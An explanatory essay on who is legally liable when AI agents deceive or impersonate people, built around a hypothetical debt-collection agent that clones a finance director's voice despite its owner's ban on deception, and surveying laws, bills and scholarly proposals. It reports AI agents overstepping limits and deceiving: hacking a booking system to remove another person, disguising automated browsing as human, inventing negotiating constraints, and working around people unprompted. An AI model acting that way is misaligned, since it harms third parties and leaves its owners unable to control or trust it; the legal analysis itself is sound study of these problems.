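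Anonymity would protect the owner in the debt-collection example much less. A blog post can damage someone without revealing its author, but the false call to the clerk ends with 40,000 pounds in the owner's bank account and an invoice in his firm's name, so the customer would know immediately whom to sue. It would be harder to find out what the owner had told the AI agent and whether he had opened its logs. The customer would need records from the owner's computer or the model's developer before the owner or developer deleted them.

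## Rules and proposals that tie an AI agent's acts to people, 2024 to 2026

An owner who ordered nothing can truthfully claim that his AI agent acted alone, but an owner who ordered the deception has a reason to claim it too. Since 2024, legislators and scholars have looked for rules under which that claim does not end the case. Version C of the debt-collection example is a hard test for such rules, because the owner forbade deception and had no warning.

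### What defendants in California can no longer argue

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill (AB 316), called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

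The bill was a precaution, since no defendant had yet succeeded with this argument, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316* (2025). The only attempt the analysis describes is Air Canada's claim about its chatbot. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They said they understood its aim but worried that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants raise any other defence and present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

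The forbidden argument is close to the permitted ones. A developer may not argue that the AI agent did it, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and the main reason will often be that the agent chose its own methods. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Another firm, Baker McKenzie, reads the statute as rejecting the claim that autonomy itself breaks the chain of accountability. If that is right, a defendant in California will have trouble arguing that an AI agent's decision was an intervening act.

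Another staff analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*, explains that claimants must still prove a duty, a breach, causation and damage. The rule would therefore do little to weaken the owner's defence in version C. Against a claim in deceit, he would not need the argument the rule forbids, because the claimant has to prove that he was dishonest and he can deny it. Against a claim in negligence, he could still argue that forbidding deception was a reasonable precaution. AB 316 covers only civil claims, so it would not affect a fraud prosecution.

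### Federal prosecutors and hacking

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the federal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against certain people who use AI. A prosecutor would use the identity fraud and wire fraud laws against someone who cloned a voice to steal money.

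However, the priority applies only to people who use AI to break into or damage a computer, or who use it during a break-in to further another crime. The order mentions AI agents as a way to "unlawfully access data or information" for later criminal use. A fraudulent phone call in a cloned voice involves no break-in, so it falls outside the priority, although prosecutors can still charge it. The order also does not change the offences or the intent they require, since a president cannot rewrite criminal law.

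A vague instruction causes the same difficulty in hacking cases as in fraud cases. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. The main American computer-intrusion offence requires intentional access without authorisation. If the man wanted only a place in the class, he would not have committed that offence, and section 4 would not change that.

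Developers may be more exposed to civil claims over computer access. Baker McKenzie describes a suit by a large online marketplace against the developer of an AI agent that browses the web for its users. The marketplace alleged that the agent entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. The developer argued that the agent inherited its users' permission to access the pages. A federal judge rejected that argument at an early stage and ordered the developer to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal. The case is about an agent posing as a human, though not as a particular person, and the marketplace did not have to find out what each user had asked for.

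In version C the AI agent used a video of a conference speech. The video was probably public, so neither the executive order nor the computer laws would apply. If the agent had taken a recording from the customer's private server, the customer could complain of a break-in, but a prosecutor would still need to show that the agent's owner intended it.

### Software as a defective product

Under product liability law, a claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely and the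 case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

The directive helps few victims of impersonation because it limits who can claim and for what. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The list does not include harm to reputation, ordinary distress or money paid to a fraudster. Parltrack's *Liability for defective products* notes an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. The exemption might cover the makers of free software for running AI agents, such as OpenClaw, the program behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

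A mother who develops a psychiatric illness after a fake kidnapping call in her daughter's voice would have an injury listed in the directive. She would still have to show that the voice-cloning tool was defective, even though it worked as designed when it cloned a voice on request. Her best argument would be that a safe tool would have checked whether the daughter had agreed to the cloning. In version C, nobody could claim under the directive, because the customer is a company that lost only money and the finance director suffered at most some distress.

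In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. If a claimant had shown that a defendant breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. (Gervais and Nay date the withdrawal a year too early.) The directive would have done little for the customer in version C, whose difficulty is showing that the owner was careless.

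Europe's AI Act may be more useful against false calls because it regulates conduct whether or not anyone suffers a particular kind of harm. Axios reports that regulators can now fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content properly. If version C had happened in the EU, a regulator could ask why the clerk did not know she was talking to a machine, and would probably not have to prove that the owner wanted to mislead her. The customer would not receive any of the fine.

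In the UK, the Law Commission doubts that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers product liability, applies to software. It plans to consider AI in a forthcoming project on product liability. American courts long treated software as information or a service, which kept most claimants from using product liability, but Gervais and Nay describe a shift away from that approach. In a 2025 case over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let claims about the chatbot's design proceed.

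### Making developers pay

American proposals go further, and several would make the company that trained the model liable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

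This proposal fits version C most closely. The customer is a third party, and neither the owner nor the developer intended the false call. The customer would not have to prove that either of them had been careless. The result might differ in version A, where the owner ordered the imitation. If "unintended" means that no human wanted the action, the developer would not be liable, and the customer would have to recover from the owner. If it means only that the developer did not want the action, the developer could have to pay for the harm done by every criminal who uses its model.

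The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill for US states that would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and companies could not force them into private arbitration. The bill would also cancel contracts that make other businesses cover these developers' losses, which would help firms that build services on someone else's model.

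A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) relies on product liability. It would treat the developer of an AI model as its manufacturer unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. If a model caused harm, everyone in its supply chain could be jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would look at its control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and the testing before its release. In version C, the customer could point out that the AI agent deceived the clerk even though the owner had forbidden deception. Ignoring a plain instruction looks more like a defect in the product than a mistake by the person who gave it.

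Two federal drafts also cover operators. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for "harm to business or consumer", so a company such as the customer might qualify. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) summarises the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Under that draft, liability in version C would again depend on what a careful owner or developer should have expected.

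Developers object that strict liability would make them pay for uses they cannot see. The same model answers millions of people, and its developer did not know that this owner had connected it to a phone line and a voice-cloning tool. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm. A developer can train a model to refuse to imitate real people, while a customer can only add an instruction, and the developer can spread the cost of claims over all its sales. But expensive claims might lead developers to withdraw useful features, such as synthetic voices for people who cannot speak. That worry is stronger for financial losses, which can multiply quickly across many users, than for physical injuries.

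Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts would not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without it, claimants would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or protecting its model. Calo expects negligence claims could still push companies towards better safeguards, as they have in computer security.

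### Treating the AI agent's purpose as a legal fact

Some scholars would start from the AI agent's own conduct and ask which human should answer for it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale, who would judge AI agents by objective standards, describe AI programs as agents that have no intentions but create risks. Gervais and Nay quote them as saying that the law has "two basic strategies" for such entities. It can attribute an intention to them or hold them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness.

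Under Ayres and Balkin's principle that using an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care, the result in version C depends on whether the court judges the agent's behaviour or the owner's. If the court compared the agent's call with a human debt collector's work, the firm would have to pay, because no reasonable collector would fake a finance director's voice. If it compared the owner with careful owners, he could win by showing that his precautions were reasonable.

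The principle itself supports comparing the AI agent with a human collector. This comparison would help the customer more in America than in England, where *Armagas* might protect the firm even if an employee had made the call.

Under this approach, the customer would not have to prove anybody's state of mind. The firm would pay for every lie, even if it had chosen a reliable AI agent and tested it for months. Under Ayres and Balkin's principle, this is justified because an American employer already pays for lies that a well-trained and closely supervised salesman tells in order to do his job. If the AI agent lies less often than the staff it replaces, the firm will pay less than before.

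Gervais and Nay prefer to attribute an intention. They think that a court should be readier to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional if five factors are present:

- The system chose its own means without step-by-step human control.
- It kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles.
- Its design predictably led people to rely on it.
- Nobody can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- Somebody deployed it in a sensitive field such as finance or healthcare, or among vulnerable people.

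In version C, the AI agent chose the voice, the recording and the words. If it turned to impersonation only after its reminders failed, it also kept pursuing its goal after meeting an obstacle. The cloned voice was likely to win the clerk's trust, although the owner had not designed it for that purpose. The other factors are weaker, because the logs may make it possible to work out what happened and a company's accounts clerk is not especially vulnerable. A court that applied the factors would probably treat the call as intentional in a civil case, even though the owner did not intend any impersonation.

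Gervais and Nay would then hold the owner's firm responsible under the rules on employers and legal agents. They argue that someone who delegates discretion takes the risk of how it is used, and that a broad instruction to an AI agent is like a broad job description. On that view, a vaguer instruction increases the liability risk of the person who gave it, which is the opposite of its effect in fraud. American courts would first have to stop treating software as a mere instrument, which is how the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats it.

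Contract law has an older precedent in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, under which a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it without human review. As Baker McKenzie points out, the Act applies only when the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which it leaves courts to decide. If the owner's AI agent had agreed a payment plan in his firm's name, he would probably have to honour it. A call in the name of the customer's finance director makes no contract for him.

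Gervais and Nay support their argument with two experiments. In 50 trials, AI agents faced repeated technical failures and never switched to a different objective. In 100 negotiations, AI agents with no script invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to get better terms. Gervais and Nay conclude that misrepresentation is a predictable result of letting AI agents negotiate. The finding is useful against an owner who calls a false statement a freak event, but inventing a budget limit is a common negotiating bluff and very different from cloning a voice. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, generated and ran the experiments and made the first assessment of the results, with little human direction.

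Gervais and Nay reject the objection that calling an AI agent's conduct intentional makes it a legal person in all but name. They argue that a person has legal status for every purpose, whereas a court can attribute intention for one purpose at a time. The same call might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution. The AI agent would acquire no rights, and a human or a company would remain responsible.

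The objection that a blameless owner would be paying for a lie has limited force in a civil case, because employers also pay for lies they did not want their employees to tell. It is much stronger in a criminal case, and Gervais and Nay want criminal law to remain a "backstop". They suggest offences modelled on reckless endangerment, for people who knowingly expose others to a substantial and unjustifiable danger by deploying an AI system without adequate controls. A prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone wanted the harm or that it happened. The owner in version C would still be innocent, because he knew of no such danger. The offence could cover the owner in version B, who had read about an earlier impersonation and let the AI agent keep running.

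### Tracing the harm through a graph

When several AI agents and companies contribute to a harm, deciding that an act was intentional does not identify who should be held responsible for it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other AI agents to collect information, and they copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The agents cannot be sued, the user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say that its product has many legitimate uses.

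Mukherjee and Chang propose that the court treat three features of the system as evidence about the people behind it. How strongly it pursues goals would stand in for intention, how it predicts consequences for foresight, and its safety measures for the standard of care. The court would then graph the causal connections among the people, companies and AI systems involved, and use the graph to divide the blame among developers, companies that adapted the model, operators and users.

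In version C, the graph would include the developer, the owner, the AI agent and the company that supplied the voice-cloning tool. It would show that the owner set the goal and banned deception, and that the voice-cloning company may have let a stranger copy a voice without asking for consent. This would help organise evidence that the parties might otherwise present as one story about a rogue machine. Those whose design or operating choices contributed to the call would pay. The claimant would have to prove those choices, which would require logs and probably an expert.

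The framework's weak point is its stand-in for intention. Developers build AI agents to pursue goals, so almost every agent would show strong evidence of "intent", including one whose owner had forbidden what it did. A prosecutor who relied on that evidence in version C would be using a fact about the machine to prove something false about the owner. Mukherjee and Chang present their framework as a way to assess evidence under existing doctrines, not as a new ground of liability, and a careful court could give the safety measures most of the weight. The inquiry would then be close to an ordinary negligence claim, with the evidence set out more clearly. None of their five case studies, which include a self-driving car collision and a price-fixing algorithm, tests the framework on impersonation.

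### Strict liability for users

Krook would impose duties directly on the people who instruct AI agents. He works through five situations: an AI agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal, a user who orders a crime, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a hierarchy of AI agents that instruct one another. In each, he considers the user, the AI agent, the developer and any human the AI agent hires for an errand. Of these twenty cases, he finds one in which the party is clearly guilty, ten that depend on knowledge, intention or negligence, and nine in which the party escapes liability.

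The count makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the twenty answers concern the AI agent itself, which no court can convict, and there is no gap if at least one person is guilty. The first situation is the important one because it corresponds to version C, in which the user wanted no crime, the developer did not foresee one, and a hired helper may not have known what was going on.

Krook proposes strict liability for users, and for the people whom AI agents hire, when a risk is common knowledge. A prosecutor would have to show that the risk was widely known, but not that the user knew of it. He compares the user to the keeper of an animal, and admits that the user might escape liability if the AI agent had never behaved dangerously before. His proposal would therefore do little about new kinds of misconduct.

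The owner in version C might be guilty under this rule by December 2026. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have both reported incidents in which AI agents deceived or worked around people without being told to. But specialists know more about these incidents than the owner of a small firm does, and none involved a cloned voice. Whether he committed an offence could depend on how widely newspapers had covered incidents involving other people's AI agents.

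The main objection to strict liability is that it would punish someone who had tried to prevent the harm. Krook replies that it encourages vigilance and deters others, and that the law already uses it for dangerous commercial activities such as making chemicals and disposing of waste. But those industries have licences and trained staff, while anyone can start an AI agent with one sentence. A better rule would give users who had taken reasonable precautions a defence, like the one Tesco relied on over its washing powder. The offence should also have a modest penalty and its own name, so that a conviction for failing to control an AI agent does not label the owner a fraudster.

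Without such an offence, the prosecution could not rely on the foresight test that Krook applies, because *Jogee* ended that test in England and there was no initial crime to join in version C.

Krook also considers making it an offence to bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaking). This would cover some people who now say that the AI agent went further than they asked, because prosecutors could use the written instructions to prove the bypass. He notes that it could also catch researchers who bypass safeguards to find weaknesses, so it would need an exception or a requirement of harmful purpose. It would not affect the owner in version C, who bypassed no safeguards.

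For companies, Krook draws on an Australian idea called systems intentionality, under which a court can find a company's state of mind in its policies and practices. He cites *Productivity Partners* (2024), in which Australia's High Court upheld a finding that a college had acted unconscionably after it removed checks that protected students from misconduct by its recruiters. The judges did not need to find one employee who had intended each mistreated student's loss. The idea could fit AI agents well. If a firm removed human approval of calls because it slowed down collections, a court could examine that choice even if no employee knew of any particular lie. The owner in version C removed no checks and added a ban, so the idea would not count against him.

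### An AI agent with its own money

If an AI agent were a legal person, the customer in version C could sue the agent itself. Besides this benefit to victims, the Law Commission mentions that separating developers from their systems' liabilities might encourage innovation, and that making a system liable might give it a reason to behave safely. But legislators would have to decide how to identify each AI system, how it could hold money, how a court could punish it and what standard of care to apply. The standard of a reasonable professional may not suit a system that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

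The customer's practical problem would be that the AI agent has no money. Ancient Rome faced a similar problem with slaves, who could trade but had no legal personality. Mukherjee and Chang describe the *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to manage. If the slave made a deal on the master's orders, the master was liable for the whole debt. If the slave was only managing the fund, creditors could recover up to its value. In the debt-collection example, the owner would be fully liable in version A and liable only up to the amount he had set aside in version C. Unless the law required a minimum, many owners would set aside very little.

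Krook describes a modern proposal to group a user's AI agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation" with a human owner whom the authorities could identify. The corporation could make contracts, hold money and pay fines. The proposal is meant to address the difficulty of telling which agent committed a wrong when agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. A fine could bankrupt the whole group, though its owner might then start another. Krook doubts that the proposal solves the problem and would keep users liable.

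Owners can already come close to this arrangement. According to Gervais and Nay, several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If the company in version C had 500 pounds in its account, the customer might recover no more than that, unless a court also held the owner liable. AI systems could in this way become the "liability shields" that the Law Commission warns about. Mukherjee and Chang note that Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, but here the legal person is the company, not the AI system that runs it.

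In England, making an AI agent a legal person could leave its owner worse off. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce ruled out vicarious liability only because an AI system has no liability to transfer. If Parliament made the AI agent a person that could commit deceit, the customer could argue that the owner's relationship with it was akin to employment, which would make the owner vicariously liable. To protect the owner, Parliament would have to exclude vicarious liability expressly, and the customer could then claim only against an AI agent with no money.

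Gervais and Nay would guarantee compensation through compulsory insurance or a shared fund, without making the AI agent a legal person. The customer in version C would have to prove the false call and the resulting loss, but not that the owner had been dishonest or careless. Insurance can weaken deterrence, because the owner no longer pays for each deception. An insurer could counter that by charging more if the owner left the voice-cloning tool switched on or let the AI agent make calls without approval.
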